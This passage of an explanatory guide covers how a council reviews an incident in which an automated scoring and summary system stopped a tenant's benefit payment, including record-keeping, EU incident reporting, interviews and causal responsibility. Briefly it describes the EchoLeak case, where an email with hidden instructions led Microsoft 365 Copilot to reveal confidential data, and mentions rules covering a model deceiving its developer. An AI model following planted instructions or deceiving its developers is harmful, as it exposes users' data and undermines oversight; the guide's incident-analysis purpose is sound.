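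It is harder to decide who may read the decision journal. The tenant should be able to see the caseworker's reasons for a decision about her. But if he knows that she may read "what I did not check", he may leave it blank. Without access, she might never learn that nobody had opened her file, so the council should probably accept the risk of blank entries and give her access, while barring managers from using honest entries against the caseworker.

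### How staff respond to record-keeping

People change how they work when they know that someone may examine the record. Chappidi and colleagues call this *accountability capture*, in which an organisation rearranges its work to produce records for accountability, with side effects that may be unintended. They give the example of companies that log when employees tap their cards to enter the office. Some employees tapped in, had a coffee and left, so Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

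The same could happen with review times. If the council ordered caseworkers to spend at least five minutes on each claim, they could leave the file open while doing something else. The log would then show at least five minutes for a claim that had received only 40 seconds of attention, and the next reviewer could no longer tell.

In the survey of 100 practitioners, 87% said their organisation recorded information about its algorithmic systems automatically, and 47% said it also kept some records by hand. Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. Some said employees had become more careful and thorough. But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One reason may be that some organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance, as 47% of respondents reported. Respondents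 described some colleagues as "depressed or less focused", and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

These percentages come from a small, unusual sample. Chappidi and colleagues recruited people with software development experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 100 respondents came from 21 countries and many industries, and most had no more than five years' experience. They reported what they had noticed at work, and nobody checked their answers against the organisations' records. The survey shows that evasion happens in a range of workplaces, and respondents may not have noticed all of it. But the 23 respondents don't show that 23% of employees evade record-keeping, or that benefits caseworkers would behave the same way.

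Respondents suggested explaining why the organisation needs the records, training people and consulting those affected. Chappidi and colleagues add that employers could restrict the use of records for monitoring staff, and should regularly check that the categories in a record match the work people do. A benefits office could apply this in several ways:

- Let caseworkers try out the form before it becomes compulsory, and remove any field that they can't answer truthfully.
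- Set no targets for review times, override rates or the number of words in a journal entry.
- Choose claims for checking at random and without notice, so that nobody can adjust the data just before an audit.
- Show staff an example of a record that led the council to fix a quota or a screen, so that they can see who benefits.

The survey didn't test whether any of these measures work, so the council should try each of them in a few teams first.

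### What reports to authorities ask for and leave out

Some incidents have to be reported to a regulator while the council is still investigating. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. It must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, or two days if the incident is a widespread infringement of the law or seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

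The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule would help the council, which may need the original model for a replay.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. The law firm Freshfields explains that a provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours.

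The one wrong address in the tenant's case probably isn't a serious incident under the AI Act. The Act limits the term to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the old addresses mostly affected one ethnic group, the scores might breach discrimination law, but the council could discover that only by comparing many claims. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) confirms that the Act doesn't require anyone to report incidents that aren't serious.

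American laws on the most capable AI models would not cover the case either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares reporting rules in several places. California requires developers of these models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition, which includes some events before any harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU definition mainly covers harm that has already happened.

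The EU rules therefore don't require anyone to report most near misses. Suppose another caseworker had opened a file in January, found a corrected address and continued the payment. The fault would have been the same as in the tenant's case, but nobody would have had to report it. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely used system for doing so.

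Article 73 also doesn't explicitly require a report to describe how people used the system's output. A vendor could report an outdated address record and a corrected database without mentioning the 40-second review or the batch of 25. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need this organisational context, including approvals, safeguards and changes made after the system went into use.

The council can fill part of this gap with records it already has. Whenever a caseworker overrides a recommendation and a full check shows the override was right, the council has found a near miss. If it reads these cases every month, five overrides that mention old addresses might be enough to reveal the fault before anyone loses a payment. The council should also give staff and tenants an easy way to report problems, because automatic monitoring misses many of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study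 of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

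## Carrying out the review after an incident

The council's review starts when the tenant complains, on about 2 October. This example assumes that the caseworker wrote no journal entry and that the council and its vendor keep their logs for a year, so the reviewer has five months before the software deletes the machine entries from 2 March. The steps, in order, are to freeze the records, build a timeline, work out what information each link received, interview people, form and test explanations, write the findings, choose changes, and later check whether the changes worked.

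The reviewer should come from outside the benefits team and should ask the tenant which questions she wants answered. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022), last revised in 2025, advises agreeing the timetable of a full investigation with the people affected. Under the guide, most reviews should take one to three months and none more than six. The guide is part of the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), which health services in England have to follow. It also lets an organisation skip the review if it already understands that type of incident and is fixing the causes. If the council had known about the old addresses for months, it would do better to spend its time correcting them than reviewing the incident.

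### Freezing the evidence

The council should restore the tenant's payment at once. But someone should copy her faulty address record before anyone corrects it, because the correction would otherwise destroy evidence.

The council then stops automatic deletion of everything connected with run 5512 and asks its suppliers to do the same. It copies the entries to storage that the benefits team can't edit, with a hash of each copy. It also has to preserve the versions in use on 2 March: the scoring model, the language model, the summary instructions, the threshold and the casework software. The casework software is easy to forget, but without it nobody can show the caseworker the screen as it was that day.

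A supplier may have no records left to preserve. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreed with some customers to store nothing. A provider with a 30-day limit would have deleted the request for the tenant's summary in early April, six months before she complained. The council would then have to rely on its own copy of the request.

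### One timeline from several clocks

Step numbers put the events of run 5512 in order, but they don't show how long anything took, and they leave out earlier events such as the arrival of the letter. The reviewer therefore also needs times, which come from different clocks.

One problem is time zones. A log that uses Coordinated Universal Time agrees with British local time on 2 March but is an hour behind it from late March to late October, including on the day of the complaint. Another is that a clock may simply be wrong. The reviewer can measure the error wherever two systems exchanged a message and a reply:

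((B receives − A sends) + (B replies − A receives)) ÷ 2

Suppose the casework system logs sending the supervisor's approval at 16:30:00 and receiving confirmation at 16:30:08, while the payment system logs receiving the approval at 16:27:59 and replying at 16:28:05. The payment system's times are 121 and 123 seconds earlier than the casework system's, so its clock is about 122 seconds slow. The two messages together spent two seconds in transit, so this estimate can be wrong by at most one second. Without the correction, the payment would appear to have stopped two minutes before the supervisor approved it.

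The corrected timeline looks like this. The times after 09:05 are made up.

| When | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Previous August | Last update of the address record | Vendor's log |
| 9 January | Letter with the new address arrives | Case file |
| 9 January to 2 March | No sign that anyone updated the record | Address database |
| 2 March, 02:14 | Model scores the claim 83 | Vendor's log |
| 09:05 | Language model omits the letter | Council's model log |
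| 10:12:00 | Caseworker opens the claim | Casework log |
| 10:12:40 | Caseworker accepts the recommendation | Casework log |
| 16:30 | Supervisor approves 25 claims; payment stops | Casework and payment logs |
| About 2 October | Tenant complains | Complaints register |

NHS England treats a timeline as a working document that helps people notice gaps. The third row here records no event, but it is probably the most useful because it shows that the correction went no further than the case file.

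### What each link saw

The reviewer next reconstructs what each person and system had available before judging what they did with it. Dekker (2002), a researcher on human error, wanted investigators to stop judging people in hindsight and proposed a method for finding out how their actions made sense to them at the time. Safety specialists use the term *local rationality* for the principle that people do what makes sense to them at the time. According to the Canada Energy Regulator's *Local Rationality*, this depends on where their attention is, what their goals are and what resources they think they have.

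The principle changes how a reviewer describes events. "The caseworker failed to open document 12" compares him with someone who already knows what document 12 says, without explaining what he did. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, distinguishes available information from information that people can observe. The letter was available to the caseworker because it was in the file, but the stored image of his screen shows a recommendation to stop, a score of 83 and a summary that doesn't mention the letter. The supervisor may have had only a list of 25 claim numbers, and the payment system had only an approval.

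With enough effort, a reviewer can make almost any action look sensible, even a careless one. Comparing the caseworker with his colleagues helps guard against this. If they spent a median of 45 seconds on similar claims, his 40 seconds were normal, and the way the council organised the work probably explains them. If they usually took six minutes and opened the file, the reviewer has to find out what was different about him or about that morning. It is sensible to start by assuming, as the MIT slides advise, that "nobody comes to work to do a bad job", but evidence can overturn that assumption.

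### Interviewing without leading

Logs don't record what people were trying to do, so the reviewer has to ask them. A written statement covers only what its writer thought to include, and it doesn't let the reviewer ask follow-up questions. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems in English health care, reports in *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* that staff who are short of time still rely on written statements, although PSIRF recommends interviews and discussions. The report draws only on interviews with HSSIB's own staff, but they train and advise hundreds of investigators.

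The wording of a question can change the answer. In an experiment Loftus and Palmer published in 1974, students watched films of car crashes and estimated the speed of the cars. The average estimate was about 41 miles an hour if the question was how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and 34 if the verb was "hit".

| Leading question | What it gives away | Open question |
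|---|---|---|
| Why didn't you read the letter? | There was a letter, and he should have read it | What did you look at before you decided? |
| Were you under pressure to finish? | Pressure would be an acceptable excuse | What was the workload like that morning? |
| Did you trust the score too much? | The score was wrong | What did a score of 83 mean to you? |

*Local rationality questions* (Roe, 2024) collects open questions of this sort. One is how the interviewee would have described the situation to a colleague at that point, which encourages them to answer from what they knew then.

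The *cognitive interview* is an established technique for helping people remember more. The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed it in the 1980s for police interviews with witnesses. The interviewee mentally returns to the scene, reports everything that comes to mind, however trivial, and goes through the events again in a different order. The original version also asks for the events from another person's viewpoint, but a reviewer can leave this out because it invites guessing. A 2010 meta-analysis by Memon, Meissner and Fraser found that the technique produced many more correct details than ordinary interviews, along with a small increase in wrong ones. The council could interview the caseworker at his old desk, starting with what he did when he arrived that day.

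Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the *critical decision method* in the 1980s while studying fire commanders. The interviewer and interviewee go through one incident four times. First, the interviewee tells the story without interruption. Second, they build a timeline together and mark the points where a decision was possible. Third, the interviewer asks what the interviewee noticed, wanted and considered at each point. Fourth, the interviewer asks what the interviewee would have done if some detail had been different.

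This works best for incidents that people remember well. The tenant's claim may have been one of 50 that day, and the caseworker may not remember it. The reviewer could instead ask about a claim he does remember, such as one where he overrode the recommendation, to learn what normally makes him open a file.

### When to show the record

Once the caseworker has seen the log, neither he nor the reviewer can easily separate what he remembers from what he has just read. But after seven months he may need the record to remember anything. The solution is to show it in stages, after explaining who may later read his answers:

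1. Ask how he usually worked in March, before discussing the tenant's claim.
2. Ask what he remembers of her claim, and write it down even if the answer is "nothing".
3. Show him the stored screen, without the letter, and ask him to talk through what he would have looked at.
4. Show him the timeline and ask about any differences from his account.
5. Show him the letter last, and ask how it could have reached him.

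The reviewer should tell the person being interviewed at the start that he will see the record, so that it doesn't feel like a trap. The notes should mark which answers he gave before and after seeing each item in it. If he remembers spending several minutes on the claim and the log shows 40 seconds, the log could be wrong. For example, the software might start timing only when the second page loads.

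NHS England suggests discussing incidents that happened long ago with the whole team, after watching people work. The reviewer could ask three caseworkers to process test claims on the March version of the software. This would show what that screen leads people to do, though it wouldn't recover the original caseworker's memory.

### Forming explanations and testing them

The reviewer should write down several explanations before testing any of them, each with a result that would count against it. Otherwise the reviewer tends to accept the first plausible one. Language models can help produce the list. Sidhu and colleagues describe work by Mylius in 2024 that used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. They also say that incident analysis is still at an early stage in AI safety.

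For the AI part of the chain, Ezell and colleagues offer a framework that links each possible cause to the information needed to test it. It has three categories:

- *System factors* are the parts of an AI system that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and the *scaffolding*, the software that connects the model to its inputs and tools.
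- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use. They include how clear the task was, which tools the system had and what information reached it.
- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use these words to describe a system's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

Reviewers use activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of its tools. Some of this information is relevant to only one category of factors. Reviewers use tool details to test contextual factors, and logs of changes to the system to test system factors. The model's outputs and reasoning traces can be relevant to all three categories. The table applies the framework to the missing letter.

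| Category | Possible explanation | Information that tests it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Scaffolding removed the letter | The request as sent | Ruled out: all 17 documents reached the model |
| System | The length limit cut the summary short | Output length and settings | Ruled out: 240 words, with a limit of 300 |
| System | The instructions excluded letters | Summary instructions, version 6 | The reviewer reads them |
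| Contextual | The letter mentions the address only in passing | Document 12 | Replay with the letter reworded |
| Cognitive (observation) | The model missed the letter among 17 documents | Reasoning trace, if stored | Replay with fewer documents |
| Cognitive (understanding) | The model treated the address as irrelevant | Reasoning trace, if stored | Replay with an instruction that addresses matter |

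The last two explanations need different repairs but are hard to distinguish without good records. Ezell and colleagues found the same difficulty in EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public information didn't show whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would have needed the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the documentation of Copilot's defences.

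Ezell and colleagues don't claim that their list of causes is complete. Their framework is also designed for AI agents, so it doesn't lead a reviewer to ask about a batch of 25 or a daily quota. The reviewer has to consider separately why the people acted as they did. For example, the caseworker may have lacked time, believed that the summary was complete or found the file too slow to open. Work records, training materials and the test claims can help the reviewer decide between these explanations.

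The scoring model is easier to test. The vendor reruns version 3.2 with the new address and everything else unchanged. If the score falls below 70, the claim would not have reached the caseworker had the address been current. Comparing how much each link contributed takes more than this one rerun.

### What each method makes a reviewer look for

The review method partly determines which explanations a reviewer thinks of. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us about accident causation?* (2019) names four methods that safety researchers have used widely since 2000, including AcciMap and CAST. The table compares these two with root cause analysis, PSIRF and the *blameless postmortem*, which software teams write after a failure.

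| Method | What the reviewer looks for | Likely focus in the benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause analysis | The cause behind the cause, often by asking "why?" repeatedly | Nobody updated the address |
| AcciMap | Causes at every level from front-line staff to government, and the links between levels | National pressure to reduce benefit errors, the council's quota, the quick review |
| CAST | What each part of the system had to control, what the people running it believed, and what feedback they lacked | No route from the case file to the vendor's data |
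| PSIRF | How people normally do the work, and what shapes it | Why caseworkers rarely open files |
| Blameless postmortem | Impact, detection, repair, and follow-up tasks with named owners | Why seven months passed before anyone noticed |

Root cause analysis has the most critics. NHS England states that the method was meant to cover the whole system but in practice leads to simple chains of cause and effect. *The Field Guide* (Dekker, 2017) rejects the idea of a single root cause because an accident requires several factors, which are each necessary but sufficient only together. In the benefits case, a reviewer who looked no further than the outdated address would leave the summary tool unchanged.

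Nancy Leveson sets out CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. MIT slides apply it to Comair Flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after taking off from a runway that was too short. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The analyst starts with the crew and adds other parties as needed to explain what the crew did. For each party, the analyst lists its responsibilities, unsafe actions and mistaken beliefs, and the circumstances in which it acted.

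The crew believed they were on the correct runway, and their chart didn't show a change to the taxi route during construction. The airport had faxed a notice about local conditions to the airline, but the airline left it out of the flight papers because it relied on a radio broadcast for such notices. The air traffic controller, who was working alone, hadn't included all the notices in the broadcast. The information existed, like the letter in the tenant's file, but several organisations each assumed that another would deliver it.

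PSIRF recommends the SEIPS framework, which covers people, tasks, tools, the working environment, the organisation and outside influences. PSIRF also has reviewers study *everyday work*, meaning how people do a job when nothing goes wrong.

Reviewers using CAST and PSIRF could each find something in the benefits case that the other misses. A CAST analyst who drew the connections between the council and the vendor would see that the vendor's staff believed the council sent them corrections, the council's post room staff believed that filing a letter was enough, and no procedure connected the two. A PSIRF reviewer watching the caseworkers wouldn't see this, because the correction never reaches them. HSSIB reports that PSIRF investigations often cover only one part of a patient's care, because a single organisation finds it hard to coordinate several.

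Suppose the PSIRF reviewer notices that the document store needs a separate login that takes two minutes. Caseworkers have learned to open the file only when the summary mentions a dispute. This habit isn't in any manual, and they don't think of it as unusual, so a CAST analyst working from documents and interviews could record that caseworkers trusted the summary without ever hearing about the login.

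An experienced reviewer might ask both methods' questions, since neither excludes the other, but experienced reviewers are scarce. By July 2025, 21,952 health staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 had finished it. HSSIB's staff describe beginners who sort facts into the SEIPS categories without working out how they affect each other.

### Writing the findings

Each finding should give the evidence for it and say how certain it is. A report on the benefits case might include these:

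- **Established:** the model scored the claim using an address record from August, although the council had received a correction on 9 January (vendor's log; document 12).
- **Probable:** the caseworker didn't open the file because staff normally opened it only when the summary mentioned a dispute (review times; three test sessions; interviews).
- **Unknown:** why the language model left out the letter, as it did again in 46 of 200 replays.

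The people interviewed should check a draft for factual errors. The reviewer should report to someone who doesn't run the benefits service. Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* says that investigators sometimes identify causes but leave them out of the report, often because of organisational politics. In the benefits case, the quota is probably the finding most likely to be left out.

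### Ranking the changes

Many reviews find serious problems and then recommend very little. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident Investigations*, a review of earlier research, found that fewer than 7% of recommendations could count as strong or aimed at the system. *Our first review* found that most recommendations from root cause analyses in Hong Kong's public hospitals were weak. When a panel blamed staff behaviour, it usually recommended discussing the incident at a meeting, retraining the person or holding a one-off course. After one patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic, the panel blamed unclear communication between staff without explaining what had been unclear, and recommended telling other staff about the incident.

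*Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* likewise found that most proposals and actions were weak or vague. All three studies come from health care and rate the type of action, not its results. Outside health care, the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) notes that international regulators also doubt how well organisations learn from incidents.

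The usual ranking of actions by strength comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* explains that strong actions are more likely to work and to last because they depend less on people changing what they do. Medium actions change policies or standardise communication, and weak ones rely on training or reminders. Double checks also rank as weak, which matters here because a second signature is an obvious response to a wrong approval.

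| Possible change | Strength | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remind caseworkers to read the file | Weak | They still have a quota and a slow login |
| Have a second supervisor sign each batch | Weak | She would see the same list of 25 numbers |
| Show a dated list of new documents beside the summary | Medium | It makes the letter visible, but someone has to notice it |
| Reduce the quota and remove the separate login | Medium | Opening the file becomes practical, but is still optional |
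| Send address corrections to the vendor automatically | Strong | Nobody has to remember |
| Block a stop if the file holds a newer address than the score used | Strong | The payment continues until someone resolves the conflict |

The ranking is only a guide to what will probably work. A strong action aimed at the wrong cause achieves nothing, and a block can do harm. If the software treats "Flat 2" and "Apartment 2" as different addresses, it will hold up hundreds of correct decisions, and staff will find a way around it. The council could first run the check for a month without blocking anything and count the false alarms. In the meantime, a reminder to caseworkers is better than nothing, as long as nobody then treats the incident as resolved.

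### Checking whether the changes worked

Before making a change, the council should choose a measure, a date for checking it and a person to check it. "All staff have completed the training" measures only whether the council did what it planned. A better measure is the share of stopped payments where the score was based on an older address than the one in the file.

Suppose the reviewer finds 12 such cases in a random sample of 300 stops from before the change, or 4%. Six months later, a new sample of 300 contains none. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit for a sample with no cases is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, but that is clearly better than 4%. The council should also count the claims that the new block delayed, and check that caseworkers haven't begun to rely on the block instead of reading the list of documents.

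### Do reviews help people do better?

The best evidence is on *debriefs*, or after-action reviews, in which people discuss a recent task in order to improve. In NHS England's version, they discuss what they expected to happen, what happened, what the difference was and what they can learn from it.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 people or teams. Those who held debriefs outperformed comparison groups by 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. They describe this as an improvement of about 20% to 25%. These figures appear to be percentile points, meaning that an average participant rose from the middle of the comparison group to about its 70th or 75th percentile, not that people did 25% more or better work. The debriefs lasted only 18 minutes on average. Sessions with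 a facilitator seemed more effective, but only two samples lacked one.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies and found a larger effect of 0.79, across a wider range of outcomes. Debriefs worked better when participants had an objective record of the event, such as a video. The benefit of such records is less certain than the overall effect, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found no clear benefit from them. If it holds for casework, it is another reason to keep a record of the caseworker's screen.

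These results don't transfer easily to the tenant's case. Forty of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples came from simulations, and many of the studies didn't assign participants at random. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training. People in such studies usually discuss something they have just done and then do a similar task, whereas the council's caseworker would be discussing a claim from seven months ago.

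Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also excluded any session whose main purpose was to judge people, so their results don't cover reviews that staff experience as disciplinary. The evidence therefore supports short, regular discussions of recent claims more than a single large inquiry. For example, after each month's file checks, the caseworkers could spend 20 minutes using the stored screens to discuss two claims, one that went wrong and one where somebody caught an error.

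## Working out what each link contributed

Suppose the vendor's rerun with the new address lowers the tenant's score from 83 to 41. In that case, her payment would have continued if the address record had been current. It would also have continued if the caseworker had overridden the recommendation or if the supervisor had refused to approve it. To compare these contributions, the reviewer needs a definition of cause that works when several things go wrong at once.

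### When either cause would have been enough

The usual starting point, in law as in everyday reasoning, is the *but-for test*, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The old address counts as a cause under this test.

The test fails when two causes would each have been enough. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match. If the wood was so wet that the fire needed both, each passes the test. If either would have started the fire, neither passes, because the forest would have burned anyway. The same could happen in a benefits office if the vendor's data also listed the tenant's rent twice, and either error alone would have pushed her score above 70. Whoever was responsible for one error could truthfully say that correcting it would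 have changed nothing.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual causation* that solves this problem by also applying the test under changed circumstances. In simplified form, it has three conditions:

1. The action and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some change to the other circumstances, the outcome depends on the action. If someone corrects the rent, the address decides whether the claim goes to review, so the old address is a cause. The change must not produce the result by itself, so the claim must still go to review if the rent is right and the address is old.
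3. The cause includes nothing superfluous. "The model used an old address and ran at 02:14" fails, because the time made no difference.

To apply the definition, a reviewer writes a rule for each link that gives the link's output for every possible input. The reviewer then changes one value at a time and follows the effects. The filter's rule is to review the claim if the score is above 70. The caseworker's rule is a guess about what he would have done.

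The rules also have to cover what happened between the actions and the outcome. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* uses an example from the philosophy literature in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the reviewer's model contains only the two throws and the broken bottle, both throws count as causes. If it also includes which rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts. A log can supply this detail. Suppose another department had scheduled its own stop for the evening of 2 March, using the same old address. The payment log shows that the payment had already stopped at 16:30, so the other department didn't cause the stop, even though the tenant would have lost her money that day anyway.

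A factor left out of the model can't turn out to be a cause. As Halpern points out, a model of Sam's lung cancer that leaves out smoking can't show that smoking caused it. Similarly, a reviewer whose model leaves out the daily quota will never find that the quota mattered. People who accept the definition can therefore still disagree about the model. Halpern considers this an advantage, because they are arguing about how the world works instead of what "cause" means.

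### Degree of responsibility

Under this definition, something either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern add a *degree of responsibility*:

1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the action decisive. If the action wasn't a cause, its degree is 0.

The main example is a vote among eleven people. If a candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote decides the result, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree for each of those voters is 1. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

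In the benefits case, assume that the caseworker would have continued the payment if the summary had mentioned the letter, and that the payment system would not have acted without the supervisor's approval. Changing any one link would then have saved the payment, so the scoring model, the language model, the caseworker, the supervisor and the payment system each have a degree of 1.

Five links with a degree of 1 add up to 5, so these numbers are not shares. They don't rank the links either, because the payment system, which only carried out an approval, scores as high as the caseworker. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives shares that add up to 100%. But when every link was necessary, it gives each of the five 20%, and if the reviewer counted the filter as a sixth link, each share would fall to about 17%. The causal facts of this case therefore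 can't support a statement such as "the caseworker was 30% responsible".

The degree of responsibility is more useful for planning repairs. A degree of 1 means fixing a link alone would have saved the payment, and a degree of 1/2 means something else had to change too. In the version with two data errors, the old address and the double rent each have a degree of 1/2. A council that corrected only the address would still have sent the claim to review.

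### What people knew or should have known

Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected from what they knew before acting. In their example, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because as far as each knew, he had a one-in-ten chance of firing the fatal shot.

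In the earlier sample from the benefits case, 12 of 300 stopped payments, or 4%, relied on an address older than the one in the file. If all 12 stops were wrong, and the caseworker knew this rate but nothing about the tenant's letter, his degree of blame for a wrong stop of this kind would be 0.04. At that rate, a supervisor who approves 25 stops at a time should expect an average of one such mistake per batch.

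If the caseworker should have read the letter, however, his degree of blame is close to 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Her degree of blame is 0 given what she knew, but high given what she would have learned from the medical literature. The formula can't determine which state of knowledge to use, because that depends on what the doctor's or caseworker's role required. It also leaves out intentions and the other actions open to the person, so a high degree of blame doesn't establish that someone acted wrongly.

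### Estimating a contribution from records

The language model's degree of 1 depends on the assumption that the caseworker would have continued the payment if he had known about the letter. Nobody can rerun his decision, but records of other claims can help test this assumption.

The reviewer begins with the replays. The summary mentioned the letter in 154 of the 200, which gives the reviewer many examples of what the caseworker could have seen. The reviewer then looks for similar claims, in which the score was high and the file held a newer address, and compares how often caseworkers overrode the recommendation when the summary mentioned the new address and when it didn't. Suppose they overrode it in 60 of 100 claims with the mention and 12 of 100 without.

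By this comparison, leaving out the address raised the chance of a stop from 40% to 88%. Of the 88 stops that followed an omission, about 48 would not have happened if the summary had been complete. So the chance that the omission was decisive in the tenant's case is about 48 ÷ 88, or 55%. This assumes that mentioning a new address never makes a caseworker less likely to override. It also assumes that the two groups of claims were otherwise alike, which is doubtful.

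The problem is *confounding*, where something else may affect both what the summary contains and what the caseworker does. For example, a language model is probably more likely to mention a letter that states the new address clearly, and a caseworker who sees such a letter is more likely to act on it. The table divides the same 200 claims by type of letter.

| Letter | Overrides when the summary mentioned it | Overrides when the summary omitted it |
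|---|---|---|
| Clear | 56 of 80 (70%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Vague | 4 of 20 (20%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |

Mentioning the letter now makes a difference of 40 percentage points for clear letters and 10 for vague ones. Weighted by the number of letters of each type, the average is about 24 points, half the original 48. If the tenant's letter gave her address only in passing, the chance that the omission was decisive falls to about 11%. If her letter was clear, the chance is 57%, but that figure is based on only ten claims in which the summary left out a clear letter.

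The reviewer can't divide the claims by every possible confounder, such as the caseworker's experience or a phone call from the tenant. To reduce their influence, the council can replay the summary request for each file and count how often the model mentions the letter. Among files where it does so about 77% of the time, as with the tenant's, chance largely determined whether the caseworker saw the letter in the summary, so comparing override rates within this group is much fairer. The council could also run an experiment by giving caseworkers test claims and choosing at random which version of the summary each one sees. However, people may take more care in a test, so their override rates could be higher than in ordinary work.

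### How much a person adds to the system

Override rates can also show how much human reviewers change the results overall. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, base their measure on *entropy*, which expresses uncertainty as a number. For a result with two possible values, one of which has probability *p*, it is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

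Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain result. The human's responsibility is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know what the system did, divided by the uncertainty before you knew it. This ratio is 0 if the system fully determines the outcome and 1 if knowing what the system did doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

Suppose the council's filter recommends stopping 20 of every 100 claims and lets the other 80 continue without review. Caseworkers accept 18 of the 20 recommendations, so 18% of all claims stop, which gives an entropy of 0.68. Once you know the recommendation, the outcome of the 80 claims is certain. The 20 claims recommended for stopping have an entropy of 0.47 each, so the average over all 100 is 0.094. The caseworkers' responsibility is 0.094 ÷ 0.68, or about 14%. Their responsibility would be 43% if they accepted only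 10 of the 20 recommendations, and 0 if they accepted all of them.

A figure near 0 is a useful warning that human review may be mostly a formality, but it could also mean that the recommendations were so good that nobody had a reason to reject them. A high figure doesn't prove good judgement, since caseworkers who tossed a coin over each recommendation would also score 43%. The council therefore has to check a sample of files to learn whether its caseworkers improve the results. The figure also describes a pattern across many claims, so it can't show what one caseworker contributed to one decision. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the model, calls itself a proof of concept and leaves more complex automation to future work.

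### Can software find the faulty step?

When several AI agents work on a task together, software can search the log of a failed run for the mistake. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) adopts a version of this problem in which the target is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. This applies the but-for test to each step in turn.

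Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, is a common benchmark. When it appeared, the best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Liao and colleagues' method traces a failure back through the steps that supplied its information, recording where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It also checks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then judges which correction would have prevented the failure. The method found the right agent in 74.1% of the 58 runs by a hand-designed system, and the right step in 32.8%. For the 126 runs by automatically assembled teams, the figures were 66.7% and 50.0%.

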